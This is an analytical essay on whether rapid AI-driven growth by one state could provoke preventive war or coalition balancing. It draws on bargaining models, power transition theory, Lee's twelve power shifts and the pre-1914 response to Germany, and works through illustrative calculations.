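Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defense. It also cites Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even against an AI far more capable than humans. Others expect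 espionage to make any lead short-lived. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

A rival deciding whether to attack would not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain one, or whether it would use that advantage to trample others. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes reassurance easier, because the United States only has to make trampling seem unlikely enough that war is not worth it for the rival.

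Whether a rival prefers to fight now depends on how likely it thinks it is to be trampled later and how much war would destroy. Suppose it currently gets 60 percent of each pie and would get nothing after this year if it were trampled. If war now destroyed 20 percent of the pie, the rival would prefer to fight once it thought the chance of being trampled was above 11.6 percent. If war destroyed half, the threshold would be 46 percent. If being trampled required three uncertain steps and the rival put each at 50 percent, given the ones before it, its overall estimate would be 12.5 percent. That is just enough for war in the first case and far too low in the second. If the rival expected to catch up later, it would lose less by being overtaken, and both thresholds would be higher.

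Promises of restraint face an extreme form of the problem Fearon described. A public pledge creates penalties for breaking it, but those penalties have to exceed the gains from dominating everyone else. Otherwise an aggressive state could make the same pledge as a sincere one, wait for its advantage and then break it. Penalties that look large today might also seem trivial once AI had made the leading state far richer. Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change with its leaders or opportunities, which makes the problem harder in practice than in Fearon's model, where states always want the same things.

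Rendall and colleagues note that AI might eventually help countries make binding commitments. That would remove the obstacle to agreement between two sides, but Wagner's results suggest that it could also help a group of attackers trust one another.

**What rivals can see.** Debs and Monteiro's hopeful result applies to AI only if rivals can see a dangerous build-up in time and the leader can stop it. Large data centers are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what the models inside them can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Much of the growth is also commercial, so a government that wanted to reassure a rival might have to restrain companies building AI for ordinary customers, and the rival might not believe it had done so.

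Poor visibility can also cause war by leading each side to overestimate its chance of winning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies, but couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. A country with a secret AI capability would be in a similar position. Revealing it might persuade a rival to make concessions, but could also help the rival copy or counter it.

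The largest unknown is how much a given lead in AI would improve a country's chance of winning a war (p). Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons measure what models can do, and neither can be converted into values of p. The cost of war is almost as uncertain. Nuclear retaliation could push it far above 39 percent, but it would be much lower for a rival that could sabotage an AI project without provoking a wider war. Fast growth might also lower the cost, because an economy that doubles every year would repair ordinary war damage in months. The damage would then be closer to Fearon's one-time cost than to Powell's permanent one, and a much smaller shift in power could be enough to cause war.

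## Do rising challengers cause great-power war?

In the bargaining models, the declining side starts the war because time favors its rival. In power transition theory, the best-known account of how uneven growth leads to great-power war, the rising side is mostly to blame. They have different implications for an AI leader that keeps pulling ahead, so it matters which better fits the historical record.

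### Overtaking as the moment of danger

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981) contrast it with balance-of-power theory, which they say treats each state's own strength as almost fixed, so that a state can become much stronger only by gaining allies or breaking up its rivals' alliances. They argue that power comes mainly from growth at home. A country's population sets its potential power, and how much of that potential it realizes depends on its productivity and its government's ability to mobilize people and money.

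Countries industrialize at different times, so a large one that starts late can overtake the leader. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its economy becomes larger once its output per person passes about a quarter of the American level. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) ran 29 scenarios in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*. In 26 of them, China's overall capabilities passed those of the United States before 2060, most often in the early 2040s.

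In power transition theory, the dominant country and its supporters set up the international order and take most of its benefits. A country that becomes powerful later may be dissatisfied because those benefits are already allocated. War is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful as the dominant country, and peace lasts when the dominant country is far ahead. In balance-of-power theory, as Organski and Kugler describe it, equality instead keeps the peace, and a state that gets well ahead will attack.

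The book's main test covers pairs of countries strong enough to contend for world leadership and measures their power by gross national product (GNP). Each case is one pair over roughly 20 years.

| Balance between the two contenders | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtakes | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

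All five wars coincided with an overtaking, but five of the ten overtakings occurred without war. If the 20 cases were independent, all five wars would fall among the overtakings by chance only 1.6 percent of the time. But the cases are not independent, because a world war puts several pairs of contenders at war at once, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

Organski and Kugler also found that countries defeated in major wars recover in less than two decades to where they would have been without the war. If this is right, a preventive war against a rising power usually only delays its rise. In the bargaining models, the loser does not recover, because the winner takes everything from then on.

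### Why leaders slow down

Robert Gilpin also traced great-power war to uneven growth, but he focused more on why the leader falls behind. His *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) divides national income into protection, consumption and investment. A dominant state has to pay for armies, allies and aid to maintain its position. Its military technology spreads to rivals, which makes staying ahead more expensive, while its citizens come to expect higher consumption. Investment's share of income shrinks, and growth slows.

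Gilpin's argument reverses Niou and Ordeshook's result. In their main example, the largest actor needs only a third of its stock for defense and can invest more of it than anyone else. In Gilpin's account, the leading state invests less than its rivals because it is paying for a whole international order. Gilpin weakens his own argument by noting that military costs have taken a smaller share of national income in modern times, even as weapons have become more destructive.

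Gilpin expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve, because the boost from any innovation eventually fades. If AI automated research, it might supply new innovations before the boost from the old ones faded, so the leader's slowdown could come much later than in the history Gilpin describes.

*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) defines a hegemonic war as one that decides who leads the international system. Gilpin counts three in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. He acknowledges that his theory can't predict when such a war will come or who will start it, and compares it to the theory of evolution, which explains the past better than it predicts the future. *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (Wohlforth, 2014) notes that most scholars of international relations long ago gave up looking for a simple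 causal link between the distribution of power and war.

### Does faster growth make war more likely?

In Kim and Morrow's model (*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, 1992), war breaks out only if the rising state makes a demand and the declining state resists it. Faster growth makes the declining state resist for longer, because conceding means accepting worse and worse terms, but it also gives the rising state more to gain by waiting.

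The lecture notes *War and Power* contain a version simple enough to work through. Suppose a shift takes 20 years and the two states are equal in year 10. In a war, each side loses the equivalent of half a year's control of the disputed goods, and neither side minds risk. If the rising state would win an average of 35 percent of the goods in a war at the start of the shift and 65 percent at the end, the declining state resists until about year 12. If that average rises only from 47 to 53 percent, it stops resisting before year 3.

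In the faster shift, the rising state starts a war only if it controls less than about 16 percent of what is in dispute. If it controls 20 percent, for example, it prefers to wait, even though a war in year 4 would give it 41 percent on average, because from year 12 it can get more than half without fighting. A rising state therefore has to be very dissatisfied before it attacks, which is a problem for a theory that expects it to be the aggressor.

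Kim and Morrow also doubt that grievances can build up until they cause a huge war, because a declining state that foresees the shift can make concessions along the way, and because nobody starts a war expecting it to be long and bloody. They think that one state overtaking another causes small wars, which become big ones when other powers join in. The First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the Second between Germany and Poland.

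Statistical support for power transition theory depends on which countries researchers study and how they measure power. Organski and Kugler found their pattern only among contenders for world leadership, but Houweling and Siccama later found it among all major powers. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, repeated the later study with two measures of power, total output and a composite index. They found substantial support, but its strength depended heavily on the measure used and on which countries counted as major powers. This is a serious problem for AI, where nobody has agreed on a measure of national power.

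All these tests use the power states turned out to have, but a leader deciding whether to fight has only expectations. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that the motive for preventive war depends partly on how fast leaders expect their state to decline and how far behind they expect it to end up. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, then checked whether the forecasts predicted attacks. The better a state's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely another state was to start a war against it.

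That result supports the bargaining models, in which the declining side attacks. But the researchers made the forecasts themselves, and leaders at the time may have expected something else. A model fitted to past growth would also fail to predict a sudden acceleration from AI.

### Twelve power shifts, 1860–1945

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) looked at pairs of great powers in which the weaker state's output changed by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger one's over about a decade. He kept those in which the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in a region. Ten of the 12 remaining cases ended in war.

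Lee thinks the declining state's war plan decides whether war breaks out. With a maneuver strategy, the declining state tries to get around or through the enemy's defenses and paralyze its army, so it can hope to win quickly with few losses. But this strategy depends on gaps in those defenses, which a growing enemy will soon be able to fill. It also depends on surprise, so the rising state underestimates the danger and offers too little to prevent a war. An attrition strategy, which involves wearing the enemy down in battles with heavy losses, gives the declining state less reason to hurry.

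| Declining and rising state | Declining state's strategy | Near parity or overtaking? | Who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, 1860–1870 | Maneuver | Yes | Declining state |
| Japan and Russia, 1880–1904 | Maneuver | No | Declining state |
| Germany and Russia, 1890–1914 | Maneuver | Yes | Declining state |
| Germany and the USSR, 1925–1941 | Maneuver | No | Declining state |
| Japan and the US, 1933–1941 | Maneuver | No | Declining state |
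| Britain and the US, 1860–1914 | Attrition | Yes | Nobody |
| Russia and Germany, 1870–1890 | Attrition | Yes | Nobody |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia, 1890–1914 | Attrition | No | Declining state |
| France and Germany, 1880–1914 | Attrition | No | Rising state |
| Britain and Germany, 1890–1914 | Attrition | Yes | Rising state |
| France and Germany, 1929–1939 | Attrition | No | Rising state |
| Britain and Germany, 1925–1939 | Attrition | Yes | Rising state |

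Declining states with a maneuver strategy attacked in all five cases. Lee's theory also predicts that attrition strategies lead to peace, but five of the seven cases with such strategies ended in war. His theory therefore explains seven of the 12 cases. By his count, power transition theory explains only two. War broke out in four of the six cases with parity or overtaking, and in all six cases without either.

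The comparison is somewhat unfair to power transition theory. Lee tests whether a state that catches up will attack, but Organski and Kugler expect this only of a dissatisfied state. His sample also contains no pairs of states whose relative power stayed the same, so it can't show how much more likely war is when power shifts than when it doesn't.

The 12 cases contain less information than they seem to. Eight of the ten wars are parts of the two world wars. Germany made all four attacks by a rising state, in 1914 or 1939. Lee also counts Germany in 1914 as a declining state that attacked Russia, so the same decision for war supports both theories, depending on which neighbor Germany is paired with.

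Another weakness in Lee's causal claim is that a government that already wants a war may look for a plan that promises quick victory, in which case the decision causes the plan. Lee replies that Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 with only an attrition strategy, so wanting a better plan was evidently not enough to produce one.

### Why Britain and the United States did not fight

The American economy overtook the British one in the late nineteenth century without a war. Britain gave way in several disputes. In 1895 the United States insisted on arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 Britain accepted sole American control of a future canal across Central America.

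Supporters of power transition theory reply that the United States was satisfied with the order Britain led. This could be true but is hard to check. If the only sign of satisfaction is that a country doesn't fight, the theory can't be disproved. Some researchers instead compare a challenger's alliances with the dominant state's, on the assumption that satisfied countries choose similar partners. That measure is of little use for the United States, which had no alliances before 1914.

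Lee would point out that Britain had no maneuver strategy against the United States. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) offers another explanation, that no declining democracy had ever started a preventive war. The 2003 invasion of Iraq weakened that claim, although Iraq was never a candidate to overtake the United States. Kim and Morrow's argument also fits, because Britain made concessions as its rival grew. This one peaceful case is consistent with all these explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

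### Inventing a technology or spreading it

All these accounts need to explain why one country outgrows another. A common explanation is that it dominates the newest industries, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting technology widely matters more than inventing it. In his account, power shifts through general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity across the economy but take decades to spread. The country with enough ordinary engineers to put these technologies to use everywhere benefits most.

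Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise more to the gradual spread of machinery through many industries than to its lead in cotton textiles. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States adopted machine tools more widely and became the leading economy. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding points to the wider American use of computers to explain why it didn't.

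Three cases are too few to rule out other causes, and general-purpose technologies are easier to recognize afterwards than in advance. A narrow lead can also be decisive in war even if it barely affects the economy, as with the first nuclear weapons.

For AI, whether a follower can make up for older models by using them more widely depends largely on how fast the best models improve. Suppose a country's benefit is the value of its models multiplied by the share of its firms that use them, and the follower's models are seven months behind. If the value of models doubles every year, the leader's are worth 1.5 times as much, so the follower benefits more if 60 percent of its firms use AI and only 30 percent of the leader's do. If the value doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's models are worth 3.8 times as much, and the follower would benefit less even if all its firms used AI and the leader's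 share stayed at 30 percent.

AI could also speed up its own adoption by doing the work of the engineers Ding considers important. But adoption would still matter if wider use helped improve the technology, as it does in Sytsma's model.

### When the leader is the one pulling away

Organski's theory is about a follower catching up with the leader. If the leader grew at 3 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent, the follower would take about 23 years to go from 80 percent of the leader's size, a common cutoff for parity, to 125 percent. If AI made the follower double in size every year, the same shift would take about eight months. That would make the dangerous period much shorter but leave the two sides far less time to negotiate.

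Power transition theory implies that peace becomes more secure when the leader grows faster than everyone else, because the leader moves further from parity with its rivals. Balance-of-power theory implies that the situation becomes more dangerous, because the others will unite against the leader. Suppose the leader has 30 percent of all resources, its main rival 24 percent and everyone else 46 percent. If the leader's resources grow by 10 percent each year and the others' by 3 percent, the leader will hold half of all resources after about 13 years, and its main rival will have fallen from 80 to 34 percent of the leader's size.

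Lee's cases contain some evidence that being far behind does not always stop a state from attacking. Russia's economy was much larger than Japan's in 1904 and Austria-Hungary's in 1914, and the United States' economy was much larger than Japan's in 1941. In all three cases the larger economy was also gaining ground, and Lee codes the smaller, declining state as the attacker. This evidence stands even if, as Organski and Kugler could reply, neither Japan nor Austria-Hungary was strong enough to contend for world leadership.

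After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was far stronger than any other country, and no great-power coalition went to war with it. This is the best evidence that one country can dominate without provoking a great-power war. But China was growing faster than the United States for most of that time, which gave it a good reason to wait that a rival expecting to fall further behind every year would not have.

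Recent writing on AI divides along similar lines, though mostly without naming either theory. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a race between the United States and China to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Like power transition theorists, she sees danger in uncertainty about which side is stronger, but she relies on shared knowledge to keep the peace and doesn't require one side to be far ahead.

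In the same volume, Fearon argues that even a country with massive economic and military advantages from AI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. He points out that the defender could take countermeasures and that nobody could realistically test a disarming first strike. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that is falling behind has much less to fear from decline than Japan had in 1941.

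Brundage is more worried about the follower's reaction. A state that thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Mueller, like Rendall and colleagues, thinks this could happen even if the belief is mistaken. Unlike Japan, the follower could also use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination to slow the leader's AI projects. The leader might not be able to prove who was responsible, which would make it hard to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation.

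## How did other powers respond to Germany's growth before 1914?

Imperial Germany is the usual example of a growing power that provoked a coalition. Its output more than tripled between 1870 and 1913. France, Russia and Britain had been rivals for most of the nineteenth century, but by 1907 they had settled their main disputes and drawn closer together. The figures and dates only partly support the view that this coalition was a response to Germany's growth. By 1914, German generals feared Russia, which was growing faster than Germany.

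### A gap of one percentage point

Broadberry and Klein (2011), in *Aggregate and Per Capita GDP in Europe, 1870-2000*, estimate each country's output and population within its borders at the time. Output is in billions of 1990 dollars. The steel averages below come from Munro (2013), *German Industrialization, 1850–1914*. The manufacturing shares are League of Nations estimates from the Fordham Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*.

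| | Germany | Britain | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1870 | 82 | 104 | 64 | 95 |
| Output, 1913 | 280 | 230 | 129 | 265 |
| Yearly growth, 1870–1890 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Yearly growth, 1890–1913 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Population in millions, 1870 and 1913 | 41, 67 | 31, 46 | 37, 40 | 85, 171 |
| Steel, yearly average in the 1880s (million tons) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
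| Steel, yearly average 1910–1913 (million tons) | 16.2 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1870 and 1913 | 13.2%, 15.7% | 31.8%, 14.0% | 10.3%, 6.4% | 3.7%, 5.5% |

Over the whole period Germany grew by 2.9 percent a year and Britain by 1.9 percent. At those rates, Germany's output would take about 68 years to double relative to Britain's. An economy that doubled every year while its rival grew at 3 percent would take just over a year. The gap was wider in steel, where German output grew by about 10 percent a year and British output by 4 percent, but it was still smaller than the gap between 10 and 3 percent in the earlier examples.

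How threatening Germany looks depends heavily on the measure. By 1910–1913 it made more steel than Britain, France and Russia together. But in 1913 it produced only 27 percent of the combined output of the five main European powers (Germany, Britain, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary), up from 20 percent in 1870. If the 1870–1913 growth rates had continued, Germany would have needed another 112 years to reach half.

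On these output figures, all five powers were essential in 1913, so none was in danger of elimination by Niou and Ordeshook's test. If colonies are included, Austria-Hungary is no longer essential. Carreras and Josephson, in *Growing at the Production Frontier*, put the output of the British Empire at 565 billion dollars and that of the German Empire with its colonies at 288 billion, which gives Britain 40 percent of the five powers' total and Germany 21 percent. The margins are too narrow, and the colonial figures too rough, to rely heavily on the result for Austria-Hungary.

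Germany also invested more than its rivals, as the fastest-growing actor does in the two-period model. In 1913, investment made up 23 percent of German spending, compared with 12 percent in France and under 8 percent in Britain, which sent much of its savings abroad.

Germany used surprisingly little of its growth to expand its army. Its peacetime army grew from 557,000 men in 1896 to 607,000 in 1910, about 0.6 percent a year. New laws in 1912 and 1913 then raised it to 761,000. In 1911 Germany conscripted 53 percent of the available men, while France conscripted 84 percent. The historian Niall Ferguson estimates that in 1913 Germany spent about 4 percent of its national income on defense, while France and Russia spent about 5 percent and Britain about 3 percent.

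Rowe (1999), in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, attributes the shortage of soldiers to trade. As exports boomed, workers could earn more in factories, so armies everywhere found it harder to recruit and keep good men. Each government noticed its own difficulties and feared that it was losing ground. Rowe claims only that his evidence shows the theory is plausible, and there is a rival explanation for Germany, where the army preferred farm boys and distrusted urban workers as likely socialists.

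### How the coalition formed

**France and Russia.** France wanted an ally mainly because of the army Germany already had. That army had defeated France in 1871 and taken Alsace and part of Lorraine. Germany's faster population growth made the problem worse. Germany had 11 percent more people than France in 1870, 28 percent more in 1890 and 68 percent more in 1913.

Russia's move towards France owed more to German decisions than to German growth. In 1887 Chancellor Bismarck barred the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, and Russia began borrowing in Paris instead. In 1890 his successor let a secret neutrality treaty with Russia lapse. French and Russian generals drafted a military convention in 1892, and the alliance took effect in 1894. By then Russia had grown much more slowly than Germany for two decades, which gave it a reason to want a partner, but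 Russia had remained tied to Germany for most of that time.

The 1904 agreement between Britain and France was a colonial bargain. France accepted British control of Egypt, and Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco. Neither promised to fight for the other. Both also wanted to stay out of the war that had just begun between France's ally Russia and Britain's ally Japan.

Germany then did much to turn the bargain between Britain and France into a coalition. In 1905 it challenged France's position in Morocco, partly to show the French that British friendship was worth little. Britain backed France, and the two armies' staffs began secret talks about fighting together. A second German challenge in Morocco in 1911 brought the two countries closer.

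The 1907 agreement between Britain and Russia dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet and did not mention Germany. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and suffered a revolution, so it needed peace on its borders. Britain wanted to protect India without paying for a larger army there. Ferguson argues that Britain came to terms with France and Russia because they could do its empire the most harm. On this reading, Britain was appeasing colonial rivals more than balancing against Germany. But concern about Germany also made the agreement more attractive to the British Foreign Office, and the two motives are hard to separate.

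Britain began rebuilding its navy before Germany had a large fleet. In 1889 it formally adopted the two-power standard, a commitment to match any two other navies combined. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the next two largest navies were then the French and the Russian, and both countries responded by spending more.

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a battle fleet, and its navy's tonnage more than quadrupled between 1900 and 1914. Britain began bringing battleships home from distant stations in 1904, launched the much more powerful *Dreadnought* in 1906 and ordered eight more of this type in 1909. In 1912 it moved most of its Mediterranean battleships to home waters, while France concentrated its own fleet in the Mediterranean. Britain and Germany tried to negotiate a limit on naval building but failed.

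The British naval build-up was the response most clearly aimed at Germany, but Britain was reacting to a fleet that Germany had chosen to build within reach of the British coast. German industry made the fleet affordable, but the government could have decided not to build it. The British build-up also had other motives. Admiral Fisher, who was behind the *Dreadnought*, took office in 1904 with orders to cut the naval budget, and he hoped that one type of ship could do the work of three.

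Fisher also suggested destroying the German fleet in port before it grew too strong. The British government never adopted this idea, which would have meant a preventive war in the strict sense.

Britain made concessions to the United States and moved its ships to face Germany, which was nearer and had both a powerful army and a growing fleet. Growth alone does not explain this policy, because America's share of world manufacturing rose more than Germany's. In the League of Nations figures, Britain's share fell by 18 percentage points between 1870 and 1913, while Germany's rose by 2.5 points and America's by 12.5. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives a steeper German rise, from 4.9 percent in 1860 to 13.2 percent in 1900, but the American share rose from 7.2 to 23.6 percent over the same years.

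### Balancing that left growth alone

Before 1914, France, Russia and Britain responded to Germany's growth by combining their existing strength and adding to it. They did not attack Germany, absorb a smaller state or obtain a transfer of German resources, which are the two-period model's ways of stopping a growing actor.

The other powers also kept trading with Germany. Britain remained its largest export market, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913. German output grew faster after 1890, when the coalition was forming, than before, although Munro's index of industrial output shows a slight slowdown, from about 4.5 to 4.2 percent a year. Even so, British industry was growing at only about half that rate.

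Levy argues that alliances deal with the symptoms of a future threat, whereas a preventive war may offer some hope of removing the source. The point fits the coalition against Germany, which could hope to deter or defeat Germany but did not stop it from growing larger with every year of peace.

The three powers could tolerate this because the growth was slow. In 1890 they together produced 67 percent more than Germany and Austria-Hungary, and by 1913 they still produced 55 percent more. At that pace their lead would have lasted for well over another century, so they had no urgent reason to give up profitable trade.

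France helped its weaker ally, Russia, grow. French savers bought large amounts of Russian government bonds, which helped pay for railways and industry. Shortly before the war, France agreed to further loans on condition that Russia build railways that would bring its army to the German border faster. This is close to a transfer of resources in the model, except that the money came from a coalition partner rather than from the power both feared.

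### The second growth problem

From 1890 to 1913, Russia outgrew Germany by about half a percentage point a year. If both had kept to those rates, Russian output would have passed Germany's in about 1924. This projection is fragile because Germany grew faster over the whole period from 1870, the starting year of 1890 may have been unusually poor in Russia, and Broadberry and Klein warn that data for eastern Europe are less reliable.

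German generals had a more immediate worry about their war plan, which relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full army to the front. Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 had made the plan look safer for a while. But Russia's economy and army then recovered, and in 1914 it adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. The larger army and the new railways would leave Germany much less time to defeat France.

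Germany had helped to bring this about. It passed army laws in 1912 and 1913 because its position was weakening, and France and Russia responded to them. France lengthened military service from two years to three.

In a later essay, also titled *Preventive war*, Levy writes that German military leaders expected to be able to win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and France together. He uses the Russian programme as an example of a sudden increase in military power, which ordinary measures of economies and armies fail to capture.

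The bargaining model shows how much that difference matters. France and Russia together had 49 percent of the two alliances' combined output in both 1890 and 1913, counting only Austria-Hungary on Germany's side. If Germany's chance of winning had followed output, it would hardly have changed, and Germany would have had no reason to hurry. But with the values used earlier, where war destroys 20 percent of the pie, German leaders would have preferred to fight at once if they thought they had a two in three chance of winning in 1914 and expected it to fall to about one in three by 1917. Nobody knows what odds they had in mind, though some of them talked as if the change would be about that large.

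### Did Germany choose war before it was too late?

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said several times that Germany should go to war soon. *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, a diary entry by Admiral Müller, who headed the Kaiser's naval staff office, describes the Kaiser's meeting with his military and naval leaders on December 8, 1912. It records Moltke's view that the sooner war came, the better. But Müller complained that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France, and wrote that the meeting had "almost no results."

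In the spring of 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that in two or three years Germany's enemies would be too strong. *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes Moltke's conclusion that there was "no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less pass the test. It adds that the Kaiser said much the same to the banker Max Warburg on June 21, a week before the assassination in Sarajevo. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, however, contrasts Moltke's attitude with that of the Kaiser and the political leadership.

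During the crisis, Moltke pressed for mobilization in a memorandum of July 29, published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, and regarded a two-front war as inevitable. Lambi writes in *Epilogue Conclusions* that the army saw the crisis as an opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. The army thought that its artillery was better than its enemies' and that the change to three-year service had temporarily weakened the French army.

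Scholars disagree about whether Germany fought a preventive war in 1914. Fritz Fischer, who reopened the debate in 1961, argued that German leaders used the crisis to make a bid for world power. He rejected the label of preventive war, which in his view applies only if the other side actually intends to attack within a few years. Levy calls this definition self-serving because it makes the German decision look like unprovoked aggression. He thinks the label should depend on what the attacker feared, even if the fear was mistaken.

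The political scientist Dale Copeland, by contrast, explains the war mainly by Germany's fear of decline. In his account, German leaders knew that their military superiority was at its peak, preferred a major war to falling behind Russia, and managed the crisis so that Russia would look like the aggressor. The evidence for the last point is fairly good. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg insisted on letting Russia mobilize first because he worried about Britain's reaction and believed Germany's Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war. But a government might do the same if it thought war was likely and wanted to be ready for it.

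Ferguson also stresses fear, but traces it to German weakness. He argues that political resistance to higher taxes and a larger army kept Germany from matching its rivals, and that if it had armed more, its generals might have felt secure enough to wait.

Christopher Clark spreads responsibility more widely than Fischer did, giving much more weight to Serbian, Russian and French decisions. He describes leaders in several capitals taking risks without understanding how the others would respond. Marc Trachtenberg makes a related argument, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF. He accepts that Germany fought a preventive war, but says this would not make it mainly responsible if Russian and French leaders were thinking in the same way, and he finds many signs that they were.

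Moltke clearly wanted war before 1917, but it is much less certain that Germany went to war for preventive reasons. He had urged war since 1912, yet Germany stayed out of two Balkan wars. War came only after the assassination and Austria-Hungary's decision to attack Serbia, and some German leaders hoped at first that the fighting would stay local. Levy says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

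### From Germany to AI

Germany's rivals took about twenty years to move from the first Franco-Russian convention to the division of naval duties in 1912, and even then Britain had no formal obligation to fight. They had that much time because Germany's share of output was rising slowly. An actor growing at 10 percent a year while the others grew at 3 percent would need less than six years to make the gain in share that took Germany 43 years. If it doubled every year instead, it would need about seven months. Governments could hardly settle decades of colonial disputes or build battleships in seven months.

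The coalition also made German leaders more afraid. They complained of encirclement and expected Russia and France, acting together, to endanger Germany by 1917. So a coalition strong enough to check a growing power may also give that power a reason to attack while it still can.

That lesson applies to an AI leader only if it expects its position to get worse. Germany was growing faster than Britain and France but slower than Russia and the United States. A leader that was outgrowing every rival would usually gain by waiting, while its rivals would have more reason to act soon. A coalition might still provoke such a leader to attack by threatening to cut off the chips or energy its growth depended on. The coalition against Germany did not try to cut off German supplies in peacetime.

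Governments before 1914 could also observe most of the military preparations they feared. They could count battleships under construction, follow debates about army laws and work out from new railway lines how fast an enemy could mobilize. This information did not keep the peace, and it let German generals predict when their country's military position would decline. Rivals of an AI developer would have much less information about its progress.

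## Can a coalition restrain an actor whose growth is the threat?

Germany's rivals had about twenty years to build a coalition. A faster-growing leader would leave them much less time. Suppose four actors hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 units, and the leader's stock grows by 30 percent a year while the others' stocks grow by 5 percent. The other three start with 60 units between them, and the leader catches up with them in

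ln(60/40) / (ln 1.30 − ln 1.05) = 1.9 years

If the smallest actor stays neutral, the other two have 45 units and stay ahead of the leader for only about half a year. The coalition needs both of them to start ahead. Without the actor with 20 units, the remaining two only equal the leader on the first day, and without the actor with 25, they are already behind.

The coalition has to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. If governments need a year to become convinced and six months to negotiate, they have less than five months left to act. Niou and Ordeshook's 1987 result, that the others can always block a growing actor, assumes that noticing and agreeing take no time.

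| Leader's yearly growth (others grow 5%) | Time left if all three join | Time left if the smallest stays neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 6.6 months |
| 100% | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 2.2 months | 19 days |

These times are overestimates, because allies rarely use their full combined strength. If poor coordination wasted a fifth of it, the three allies would have about 10 months instead of 23 at 30 percent growth.

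### What each strategy does to the gap

A coalition can speed up its own growth, slow the leader's, destroy some of what the leader has, or make the leader hand some of it over. The next table shows how long the leader would take to catch up with the coalition under each strategy, counting from today and assuming the strategy has a moderately large effect.

| Response | If it starts now | If it starts after a year |
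|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| The others pool resources and grow at 15% | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| The others deny the leader inputs, so it grows at 15% | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Both of these | Never | Never |
| The leader loses a quarter of its stock | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| The leader hands a quarter of its stock to the others | 4.0 years | 4.1 years |

Destroying a quarter of the leader's stock, whether done early or late, delays the danger by 16 months. Changing growth rates delays it longer the earlier the change starts. It is also the only approach in the table that can remove the danger for good, because a leader that loses resources but keeps its growth rate will catch up later. The others would have to destroy about a fifth of this leader's stock every year to hold it at 40 percent of the total by force alone.

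Pooling is the least provocative strategy, since it takes nothing from the leader. The three followers together have more than half of all resources, the size Davidson thinks a trading bloc needs to outgrow everyone else. But they have to close almost the whole gap in growth rates to gain much time. They would stay ahead for about five years at 20 percent growth, and indefinitely only at 30 percent. In AI, pooling would mean sharing chips, researchers and models, and each member would have to trust the others with its most valuable secrets.

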